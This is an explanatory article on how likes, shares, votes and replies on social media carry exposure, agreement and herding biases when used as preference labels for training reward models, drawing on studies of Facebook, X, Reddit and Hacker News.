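# Bias in social-media engagement signals used as training labels

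## What is an engagement signal, and how does it become a training label?

An engagement signal is a recorded public action on a social-media post, such as a like, share, retweet, reply or vote. Platforms collect huge numbers of these actions at almost no cost. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use some of them as training labels, meaning examples of which texts people prefer. This treats the post with more likes or votes as the better one, although those counts can also depend on how many people saw the post and whether they already agreed with it.

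Suppose someone asks on a Reddit cooking forum why a loaf of bread sinks after it leaves the oven. One user replies that the centre was underbaked, and the reply gets 40 points. Another replies that the dough rose for too long and gets 12. (Reddit's points, or karma, are roughly upvotes minus downvotes.) A developer collecting training data copies the question and both replies and labels the 40-point reply as better. This creates a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one labelled as better. A reward model, which gives any text a score, learns from many thousands of such pairs to score the reply labelled as better above the other. Some papers call it a preference model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained one on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and their paper, *WorldPM*, uses the two names interchangeably.

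The alternative is to pay people to compare texts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and counts a contract of about $500,000 among the smaller ones. A paid annotator sees both replies and must choose between them, whereas a Reddit voter may have seen only one. A training pair built from Reddit votes doesn't record whether the voters saw both replies.

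### The chain behind a recorded share

Exposure means that a post appeared on a user's screen, whether or not the user read it. Attention means that the user chose to read more of it, with or without reacting publicly. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built a mock social network that recorded attention and engagement separately, counting a click on "Read more" as attention and a like or share as engagement. They warn against treating exposure as attention, because that confuses what people could have read with what they chose to read.

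Put in order, these steps give the probability that a given user shares a given post:

P(share) = P(exposed) × P(attends, given exposed) × P(shares, given attended)

Multiplying by the number of users gives the expected count. Research on search engines has long relied on a shorter version. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) write the chance of a click as the chance that a user examines a result at its rank, times the chance that the user clicks after examining it. A missing click or retweet is therefore ambiguous, because the user may have rejected the item or never looked at it.

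The three-step product leaves out shares of posts that people have not opened. A post short enough to read in full in the feed may have nothing to open. A complete account would add a second route, directly from exposure to sharing, but the simple version is enough to show the problem.

Suppose two posts have equal merit and 10,000 people could see each one. The table shows two ways that one post could get 40 shares and the other 12.

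| What differs | Post | Exposed | Attend, given exposed | Share, given attended | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A | 40% (4,000) | 20% (800) | 5% | 40 |
| Exposure | B | 12% (1,200) | 20% (240) | 5% | 12 |
| Agreement | A | 20% (2,000) | 25% (500) | 8% | 40 |
| Agreement | B | 20% (2,000) | 20% (400) | 3% | 12 |

In the upper pair, readers behaved the same way toward both posts, but post A reached more of them. In the lower pair, both posts reached 2,000 screens, but post A better fit what its readers already believed, a property called cognitive congruence. Because the rates at each step multiply, A's modest advantage in attention and larger advantage in sharing combine into a more than threefold gap.

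A platform that logs exposure could correct the upper pair by dividing shares by views, which gives 1% for both posts. The same division leaves the lower pair at 2% and 0.6%, but a real difference in merit could also produce those figures. This matters less in web search, because Joachims and colleagues want to recover relevance to the individual user, and a user's own leanings are a legitimate part of that. Someone who wants to know which of two posts is better still has to separate merit from users' leanings after correcting for exposure.

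Shares also have timestamps, and researchers have tried to infer agreement from how long a user takes to retweet. In the statistics of waiting times, the hazard rate is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among those to whom it has not yet happened. For example, if 1,000 exposed users have not retweeted by the start of a minute and five do so during it, the hazard is 0.5% per minute. Censoring occurs when observation ends before the event has happened. If the record stops after a day, researchers know only that users who have not retweeted by then will take more than a day, if they ever do.

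### Selective exposure and dissonance

The idea that people favour agreeable messages is much older than social media. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied the 1940 American presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, and reported in *The People's Choice* that voters mostly met campaign material from the side they already favoured. This tendency to seek out content that fits one's beliefs and avoid content that does not is called selective exposure. Lowery and DeFleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, relay later criticism that the time and place of the study limit how far its findings generalise. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger offered a motive for selective exposure. He argued that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people try to reduce it, partly by avoiding information likely to add to it.

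The early experiments gave mixed results, and Freedman and Sears concluded that research had not demonstrated a general tendency to avoid unsupportive information. More recent work has converged on the finding that people prefer messages they agree with, according to *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (Wimmer, Richter and colleagues, 2026). Freedman and Sears explained one-sided exposure to information by what they called "de facto selectivity". *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* summarises the idea: education, occupation and social ties determine what information reaches people, and much of it happens to suit them.

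De facto selectivity acts on exposure, while Festinger's avoidance acts mainly on attention and sharing. Both can operate at once. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) compared the two on Facebook. According to *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), the platform's ranking of posts cut exposure to politically opposing content by an estimated 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, while users' own choices limited it more. So even a perfect record of who saw what would already reflect some agreement between users' views and the posts they saw.

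### From a label to a reward

The reward model meets none of this history. It receives the prompt, the two texts and the label. The standard way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that makes the chance of one text beating another depend on the difference between their scores. With r for a score and e for the base of natural logarithms, it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

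If A and B have equal scores, the chance is one half. If A scores 1.2 points more than B, the chance is about 77%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded winner, averaged over all pairs:

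loss = −log P(preferred text beats rejected text)

The loss for a pair is about 0.26 when the model scores the labelled winner 1.2 points above the other item, and about 1.46 when it scores the winner 1.2 points below. The correction to the scores is also larger in the second case.

In this basic form, a pair with 40 and 12 points counts as much as a pair with 40 and 39. The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book describes a variant that takes the size of the gap into account. Meta used it for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Neither version accounts for what caused the gap. Suppose that replies of one kind win 60% of their comparisons with replies of another kind. The loss is then smallest when their scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether the 60% came from merit, agreement or an early place in the thread.

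A language model then trains against the reward model. It generates replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is, in outline:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different outputs have moved. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises this movement, which keeps the model from abandoning ordinary language to get a high score. No person rates the outputs at this stage. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.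 Training encourages the model to produce more of any feature that raises the score, so a small bias in the labels can grow.

### Where the bias enters

Exposure is the most obvious source of bias. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), a collection of Reddit preference pairs, uses the time of posting to choose its pairs because earlier comments in a thread tend to be seen by more people and so score higher. Position has a similar effect in ranked feeds. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 in two stages, first what each user saw and then what each user retweeted. In the fitted model, exposure depends heavily on a user's own history and on what the most similar users retweet, so agreement again affects the signal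 at the first stage, through what users see.

In the model, accounts that post more are also seen more, although their visibility grows less than proportionally. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers had no log of what appeared on anyone's screen and inferred exposure from retweets and posting activity. Still, their model described month-to-month changes better than simply copying the previous month's retweets in every month except March 2020, when the Covid-19 outbreak hit Italy.

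A well-known author's posts reach more people, and readers may also share a post more readily when they recognize the author's name. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) describes a parallel in search called "trust bias", in which users click on highly ranked results even against their own preferences because they trust the ranking. If trust in an author works like trust in a ranking, dividing by views removes only part of the author's advantage.

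Earlier votes similarly affect later ones in two ways. Ranking systems base what they show partly on engagement, so early votes can increase a post's later exposure. They can also influence the people who see them. Reddit displays its scores, and the Stanford team cites an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013) in which a high score made further positive votes more likely. A score of forty therefore doesn't represent forty independent opinions. The team says it is unclear whether this herding changes people's preferences permanently or only temporarily.

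Finally, agreement depends as much on the audience as on the post. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* reports that left-leaning news drew more likes and shares on platforms with more liberal or neutral users, such as Bluesky, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The same article could therefore get opposite labels in datasets from different platforms.

These sources harm a reward model in different ways because the model reads only the text. If luck alone decides which reply appears first, exposure flips some labels at random, which adds noise to the scores that more data can reduce. If short replies tend to appear first because they take less time to write, exposure is correlated with length, and the reward model can learn to favour brevity for its own sake. More data then makes the model learn that bias more precisely. Agreement nearly always causes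 this second kind of error, because the opinion is visible in the text. Its effect cancels out only in forums where voters are divided evenly enough, and there are few of those.

### What "quality" means

Calling the votes biased means comparing them with a measure of quality, and studies differ in which measure they use. Quality here means merit judged apart from agreement with the text. One measure is accuracy, or whether the text's claims are true. Source reliability is easier to apply at scale because one rating of a publisher covers everything it publishes, but a careful article in a poor outlet gets too low a rating. Experts can rate the text itself, though their ratings also reflect their own tastes. A considered preference is what readers favour after reading and reflecting, rather than what they tap on while scrolling.

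A text can do well on one measure and badly on another. The Stanford team says that the preferred reply in its data is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite nothing, except in heavily moderated forums such as AskHistorians. Wang and colleagues separate two kinds of test for a related reason. In their objective tests, such as those in mathematics, the better answer is the one that matches a known solution, while in their subjective tests it is the one that people or other AI models prefer.

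Paying people to compare answers doesn't establish which answer is correct either. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. A professional baker might well prefer the 12-point reply about the sunken loaf, but either explanation could be correct for that particular loaf.

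## Do likes and shares follow agreement more than attention?

For political posts, likes and shares follow the reader's own politics much more closely than reading does. The clearest evidence comes from the mock social network that Barrie and colleagues built. Everyone in a given study got the same posts, so differences between people's feeds can't explain the result. Data from Facebook and Twitter mostly point the same way but are harder to interpret. Replies follow a different pattern from likes and shares.

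### Reading and liking in a balanced feed

The researchers filled the network with real posts by candidates in the UK's 2024 general election and by US senators. Each post broke off after about 100 characters, and participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest. A language model and the three authors rated the visible part of each post from very left to very right, and the team kept only posts on which a majority agreed. The UK feed contained 100 posts and the US feed 120, with equal numbers of very left, somewhat left, somewhat right and very right posts.

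Participants had 120 seconds to use the feed. The software shuffled the posts for each person and displayed random like and retweet counts, so neither position nor apparent popularity could systematically favour one side. Participants then placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. The team ran the study once in the UK and three times in the US. For the last US study, it recruited people to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation.

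The team estimated a "congruence gradient" for each action. It starts from the odds of the action, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In outline, the model is:

log-odds of acting = base rate for the action + person's level + post's level + g × ideology × right

Here "ideology" is how many standard deviations a person is to the right of the study's average, and "right" is 1 for a right-leaning post and 0 for a left-leaning one. The person's level accounts for people who click on almost everything, and the post's level accounts for posts that appeal to everyone. The gradient, g, measures how much more people favour right-leaning posts over left-leaning ones the further right they are. Raising e to the power of g gives an odds ratio. If g were zero, the odds ratio would be 1, and left-wing and right-wing participants would divide their clicks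 between the two kinds of post in the same way.

| Study | Read more: gradient (odds ratio) | Like: gradient (odds ratio) | Share: gradient (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.08 (1.08) | 0.56 (1.76) | 0.60 (1.82) |
| US, representative sample | 0.20 (1.22) | 1.14 (3.13) | 1.28 (3.60) |
| All four studies pooled | 0.07 (1.08) | 0.63 (1.9) | 0.63 (1.9) |

In the pooled results, being one standard deviation further to the right politically raised the odds of opening a right-leaning post, compared with a left-leaning one, by only about 8%, but nearly doubled the odds of liking or sharing one. In all four studies, politics was more strongly related to liking and sharing posts than to opening them. The team had predicted that politics would make no difference to "Read more" clicks, but the results showed a small effect.

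Suppose a person of average views would be equally likely to like a left-leaning post and a right-leaning one, but everyone who sees the two posts is one standard deviation to the right of average. If likes are rare, the right-leaning post would get about 65% of them under the pooled gradient and about 76% under the gradient from the representative US sample. "Read more" clicks would split almost evenly, at 52% to 48%. A preference pair usually records only which post got more likes, so with a few hundred likes the right-leaning post would almost always get the label "better".

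The gradients also suggest that agreement affects sharing mostly after people decide to read a post. The probability of sharing a post is the probability of attending to it times the probability that someone who attended shares it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For rare actions, log-odds are close to log-probabilities, so the gradient for sharing is roughly the gradient for attention plus the gradient for sharing among those who attended. That gives 0.63 ≈ 0.07 + 0.56, which would place about nine-tenths of the effect after the decision to read. This calculation assumes that people opened posts before sharing them, but the mock network didn't require that, and some participants may have liked a post based only on its first 100 characters.

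### How far the result carries

Anyone who scrolled through the whole feed had only about a second per post. The random order keeps this from favouring one side, but people in a hurry may open and like posts differently from people browsing at leisure. Barrie and colleagues also note that every post was political, which may have led participants to guess what the study was about. A "Read more" click is a narrow measure of attention because it misses people who only glance at a post, and it can reflect curiosity about the author.

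Their most important caveat is that account names, images and other people's replies can make a post's politics more obvious on a real platform than in the mock feed. People might then skip opposing posts more often, which would raise the gradient for attention and narrow the gap. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect this, since people choosing among news stories with clear political cues tended to read the ones they agreed with. The result therefore applies better to short posts that people come across in a feed than to the choice of a newspaper.

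The samples came from online panels. The UK model used data from 2,257 people, but only 236 people in the representative US sample clicked on anything, so the large American gradients need replication more than the British ones do. Mistakes in rating the posts are a smaller worry, because in simulations the main finding held even when the team mislabelled about 40% of the posts.

### Sorting on real platforms

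Facebook's records cover far more people, but users' friends already narrow the range of political news available to them before they choose what to like. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed political news shared among 10.1 million US users. If liberals had got their news from random Facebook users, about 45% of it would have come from the other side. Of the stories their friends actually shared, 24% did. For conservatives, the share fell less, from 40% to 35%.

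Facebook's ranking then had the modest effect mentioned earlier, reducing the opposing stories that users saw by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Users were also less likely to click on the opposing stories that did appear on screen, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, concluded that choice mattered more than ranking. These figures support that conclusion for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than choice.

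A click to read an article is closer to attention than to engagement, so these figures correspond to the "Read more" gradient. They show a moderate preference for agreeable news, which is stronger among conservatives than the pooled result from the mock network would suggest. The study can't show whether shares follow politics more closely than clicks do, because it measured a story's political leaning by the average politics of the people who shared it. Its users were also unusual in stating a political ideology on their profile. Only about a quarter of active American adults on Facebook did so, according to *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up essay by the same team. The essay also reported that, among those who did, people with weaker affiliations had more opposing content at every stage.

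In *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) measured how far liberals and conservatives formed separate audiences for news among 208 million US users during the 2020 election. This segregation was already high in the news that users could have seen, higher in the news that appeared in their feeds, and highest in the news they engaged with.

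This looks like the pattern in the mock network, but it depends on how the researchers group the news. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, pointed out that the increase appears when they group stories by website but not when they count each story separately. For example, if liberals read only a newspaper's liberal columnist and conservatives read only its conservative one, the newspaper seems to have a mixed audience although neither columnist does. Messing co-wrote the 2015 study and used to work at Facebook, so he had some stake in the dispute. But according to a caption in the 2023 paper itself, the difference between potential and engaged audiences is visible only when stories are grouped by website.

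The lack of an increase for single stories doesn't contradict Barrie and colleagues. If a story reaches only conservatives, then only conservatives can like it, whatever their reason. Lazer said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups drove much of the segregation. Much of the sorting therefore took place before users decided what to engage with. The mock network removed that earlier sorting, so it can isolate users' choices in a way the Facebook data can't.

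Facebook's feed also changed while researchers were studying it. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) warns that platforms rarely disclose such changes in full, citing the emergency "break-glass" changes Facebook made in 2020. Results from that year may not describe the platform at other times. Facebook itself has cautioned against treating engagement as a measure of exposure. In November 2020, it published lists of the news publishers and pages that reached the most Americans in one week, which differed greatly from the list of pages with the most engagement (Facebook, 2020).

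Until 2016, Twitter showed posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order, so the accounts people followed were a better guide to what they saw. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect*, used 2014 data to compare the accounts that about 5,600 people followed with the accounts they retweeted. They classified the news sites that each account linked to as moderate or hardline. For moderate users, 61% of the content from followed accounts was moderate, compared with 67% of the content from retweeted accounts. For hardline users, the hardline shares were 46% and 51%, respectively.

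These differences are small, and the measure puts the hard left and the hard right in one category, so a "match" doesn't always mean agreement. Rao and colleagues attribute the differences to users paying more attention to accounts that share their views, but they observed only what users retweeted, not what they read. People may read the accounts they follow fairly evenly and then retweet the ones they agree with, which is how participants behaved in the mock network.

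### What people mean by a share

Many people share news without opening it. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. Users hadn't clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme content and for content that matched the user's politics, and partisans did it more than politically neutral users. Sundar told Penn State that the result surprised him because he had assumed that people who share something have read it and support it.

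So the direct route from exposure to sharing, which the three-step chain leaves out, may be the usual one for links on Facebook. People who don't open a link can still read its headline and summary in the feed, though, and some may have read the article elsewhere. Sundar and colleagues conclude that superficial processing of headlines and summaries drives the spread of political content. A high share count used as a training label for a long article may therefore reflect a reaction to its headline. A reward model that receives the full text would then learn to attribute the headline's appeal to the whole article.

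Most people say they retweet what they agree with, but even more say they retweet what interests them. In *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues (2014) surveyed 316 Twitter users, 94% of whom cited personal interest in the message as a reason for retweeting. About three in four cited agreement, and similar numbers cited trustworthiness and informativeness. More than two in three said they retweeted things that would interest their followers.

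Journalists were less likely than other users to say it was important that they agreed with a message they retweeted (57% compared with 75%). Metaxas and colleagues also found 2,585 Twitter profiles with statements about whether a retweet means agreement or endorsement. In a random sample of these, just over half belonged to people or organisations in the media. The team argues that such disclaimers are evidence that a retweet usually means endorsement, since nobody would need one if readers didn't take it that way.

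The survey has clear weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, 43% of respondents had a master's degree or higher, and only 33 identified as bloggers, journalists or reporters. People may also misjudge their own motives. Still, most respondents gave several reasons for retweeting, so it is hard to treat a retweet as a pure sign of either agreement or quality.

### Replies follow a different pattern

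A reply is also an engagement signal, but people often reply to object. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied how well different actions on X, formerly Twitter, fit people's stated values (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the posts in their feeds. The users also reported how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers then used a language model to label each post with the values it expressed.

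For each person, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values. One was the person's own, and the other came from the posts that the person's action favoured. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The averages were:

| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
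|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, and reposts fit better than likes. Replies fit less well in both parties, but the correlation was negative only for Democrats, and only slightly. The evidence about replies is thin, because the data covered 961 actions by 149 people and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. That would be only about 65 replies, if the percentage applies to these actions. The correlation also describes the posts that people replied to, so it can't show whether the replies were hostile.

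The result for the feed is based on more data. Posts from accounts people followed fit their values (average correlation 0.30), but among those posts, X's "For You" ranking promoted the ones that fit less well (average correlation −0.15). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a small positive one for Republicans (0.04). An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

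In the X study, likes and reposts, which make up most engagement, went to posts that fit people's values. Some accounts of the study went beyond its data. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which partly funded the work, wrote in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users engage more with posts they disagree with than with agreeable ones, which the paper doesn't support. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) correctly separates likes, reposts and replies. Epstein does too, in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), and places the mismatch with users' values in replies.

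Replies are rare, but they could still steer the whole feed if the ranking gives them enough weight. Epstein and colleagues cite material that Twitter released in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. As a rough illustration, if replies made up 6.8% of actions and every other action counted as one like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers suggest that this creates a loop in which users reply to posts that annoy them and the ranking then shows them more such posts, but they say that future work must test this causally.

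Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X in response that the heavy weight on replies was "no longer true". 404 Media reported that Bier agreed the system for predicting replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). Bier said that in the previous month the company had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no published data for that figure. His account supports the researchers' explanation for the period they studied, since the change came almost two years after they collected their data.

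Replies are a poor substitute for likes as training labels, and adding the two together mixes approval with objection. Leaving replies out doesn't remove their influence. If a platform shows a post to more people because it expects angry replies, the post also has more chances to collect likes. A dataset made only from likes can then favour provocative posts because of their exposure, even if each person likes only what they agree with.

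### Could agreement be a judgement of truth?

Someone who believes that a tax cut will raise wages has a good reason to like a post that predicts this, because the post seems true. On this view, likes record sincere judgements of accuracy, and the two political sides like different posts because they hold different beliefs. Barrie and colleagues name both the perceived credibility of sources and the wish to reduce dissonance as explanations for selective exposure. Their gradient can't separate these explanations, because a like is recorded the same way whether the person finds the post comforting or thinks it is true.

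Their design does rule out a simpler explanation, that likes follow merits which people of all political views recognise. A post that is clearly written or states a fact everyone accepts appeals more to both sides. The model includes this appeal in the post's own level, so merit of this kind can't create a gradient.

But merit that only one side recognises could produce a positive gradient. Suppose the left-leaning posts in the feed were more accurate, and only left-wing participants knew enough to notice. They would favour those posts for their accuracy, and right-wing participants would not. The same could happen with the sides reversed. The researchers didn't measure the posts' accuracy, so they can't rule out either case.

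People mostly clicked "Read more" on opposing posts, which is some evidence that they weren't mainly trying to avoid uncomfortable information when deciding what to read, at least for short posts with weak political cues. We can infer little from these clicks about why people then withheld their likes. They may have disbelieved the posts or simply not wanted to endorse an opponent.

Sharing without clicking limits the objection further. People who haven't opened an article can't have weighed its evidence, unless they read it somewhere else. They can judge only the headline and the source, mostly against what they already believe. This can be sensible, for example when they know the publisher is reliable, but a judgement of truth that depends so much on prior beliefs is hard to distinguish from cognitive congruence.

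The other two sources help less. Metaxas and colleagues' respondents cited trust and agreement about equally often, which doesn't show whether they trusted messages because they agreed with them. The values in Epstein and colleagues' study aren't factual claims, so a preference for posts about tradition is harder to explain as a judgement of accuracy. But people with different values often hold different factual beliefs too, and a post can appeal to both a person's values and their beliefs.

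The label depends on who votes, even if every vote is a sincere judgement. Sincerity does matter when the voters know the subject. For example, if most members of a baking forum are professional bakers, their shared beliefs are good evidence about bread. But the shared beliefs of a political forum may only reflect who chose to join it.

A better test would use posts from both political sides that independent checkers had classified as accurate or inaccurate. Participants would also rate how believable each post seemed. If the gradient disappeared among posts that a person found equally believable, perceived truth could account for it, and if some of it remained, another motive would have to be involved. People may find a post believable partly because they want it to be true, which would weaken even this test.

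## How much do votes and shares say about quality?

Votes are a fairly good guide to quality if quality means what the same audience would choose after seeing every post equally often. They are a much weaker guide to accuracy. They also differ from what people say they want when asked, although those answers have their own political bias.

The argument for using votes is that a crowd can judge better than an individual. Suppose 25 people vote on which of two replies is better, and each person independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 85% of the time, because many individual errors cancel out. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites Francis Galton, who found more than a century ago that the median of a group's estimates can be more accurate than experts' estimates. But this works only if voters are right more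 often than not and don't copy each other. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 85% of the time. If the last 22 voters simply copy the first three, their votes add no information.

### The influence of earlier votes

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested what happens when people can see each other's choices. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software assigned each of the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

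The researchers defined a song's quality as its share of downloads among the people who couldn't see the counts. This is popularity without social influence, so it depends on that audience's tastes.

Seeing the download counts affected which songs became popular. A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that couldn't see the counts, and downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One version of the experiment showed the songs in random positions, and another sorted them by downloads. Sorting made the results more unequal and harder to predict.

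*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) reports that Krumme and colleagues later analysed the same data and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it. The influence therefore acted on attention, and dividing downloads by listens would remove most of it.

Votes on comments are harder to correct, because an earlier vote can change how people judge what they have read. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a randomised experiment on a Reddit-like news site. Over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, adding an up-vote to some and a down-vote to others. Aral explained to MIT News that they needed to randomise because a comment with a high score may simply be good.

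Taylor (2013) reports in a *Science* paper on social influence bias that adding an up-vote to a comment raised its final score by 25%. Adding a down-vote made no difference on average, since some users followed it and others corrected it. The team followed the same users over time to check whether the added votes had attracted more generous voters. They found little sign that different kinds of people turned out to vote, but the proportion of up-votes did change within groups of users. Better placement can't explain the result either, because the site ordered comments by time, not score.

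Under the formula that Stoddard describes, Reddit ranked posts within a forum by their age and the logarithm of their score, so going from 1 point to 10 raised a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Glenski and Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. They added one random vote to posts and comments within an hour of posting. Four days later, they compared the final scores, excluding the added vote, with those of untouched posts and comments.

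| Added vote | Effect on posts (93,019 in the experiment) | Effect on comments (96,486 in the experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| One up-vote | +11% | No significant change |
| One down-vote | −5% | −37% |

In this experiment, users did not correct an unfair down-vote. The averages are somewhat unstable because a few posts and comments get very high scores, and an up-vote did help comments according to some of the team's statistical tests. The size of the effect on comments is therefore uncertain, and the two experiments gave different results for down-votes.

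An early vote is more likely to reverse a preference pair when the two scores are close. A 25% boost to the reply with 12 points wouldn't bring it near the one with 40, but the same boost would lift a reply from 10 points to 12.5, ahead of one with 11. These experiments added votes at random, whereas real first votes reflect readers' opinions. If the first readers of a reply hold the forum's usual views, herding increases the effect of those views on its score.

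### Estimating quality from vote histories

Stoddard tried to estimate how many votes articles would have received without these effects. The study defines quality as the score an article would get if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, with scores and comment counts hidden. For about two weeks in May and June 2014, Stoddard recorded each article's position and votes every ten minutes on several large subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and on Hacker News, a similar site about programming and technology.

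An article's position in a ranking affects how many votes it gets. Some Hacker News articles entered the main ranking with exactly three up-votes within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended mostly on which other articles were in the ranking at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with medians of 5 on the second page and 4 on the third.

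The full method estimates all the influences together. In outline:

expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log of current score)

Each position in the list has its own effect, and each article has a single quality. Articles move up and down the list, so comparing the same article in different positions helps identify the effect of position. Comparing different articles in the same position then helps identify quality. The constants a and b allow for fading interest and the influence of the visible score.

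Stoddard tested the method on the Music Lab, where the songs' success without visible counts was known. Using data from only the eight worlds with visible counts, the method predicted the songs' relative success in the world without visible counts very well, but it underestimated total downloads.

The next table gives the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score on each site. The last column roughly converts this into something closer to a training label, namely the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen articles is also the higher-quality one. The conversion assumes that quality and score follow a joint bell-shaped distribution after rescaling.

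| Site | Correlation of quality and score | Higher score goes to better article |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | about 80% |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | about 78% |
| r/videos | 0.63 | about 72% |
| r/pics | 0.63 | about 72% |
| r/news | 0.59 | about 71% |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | about 69% |

This is the best evidence here in favour of votes. Stoddard had expected a weaker relationship, but found few mediocre articles among the most popular and few excellent ones with low scores. A developer who paired articles at random would still label between a fifth and a third of the pairs wrongly by this measure, though there should be fewer errors among pairs with large gaps in score.

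The correlations probably overstate how closely votes match quality, because the same votes produce both the score and the estimate of quality. An article that gets a lucky run of votes will look both more popular and better. A more serious problem is that Stoddard had to leave out articles that almost nobody saw. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The correlations therefore apply only to articles that had already received a reasonable amount of attention.

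Good posts get lost in this way. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, reports Gilbert's finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. It also describes a study of resubmitted pictures that supports the idea that good content "speaks for itself". Both can be true because a good post that is overlooked at first can succeed when someone reposts it. Stoddard found that, among videos that became popular on r/videos and had more than a million views on YouTube, 59% succeeded on the first submission and the others needed at least one more. A reply in a discussion thread rarely gets a second chance, so reposting can't help the kind of text that developers usually take from Reddit.

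Even a perfect estimate of this kind would still mix merit with agreement, because it corrects only for exposure, age and visible scores.

### Separating reputation from agreement

One way to separate the two is to look for news that people share even when it comes from an outlet far from their own politics. Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2019), in *News by Popular Demand*, built a model of this kind. For each user and news outlet, it treats the appeal of sharing as the sum of three parts:

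appeal = −α × (user's position − outlet's position)² + user's attention to the issue + outlet's reputation

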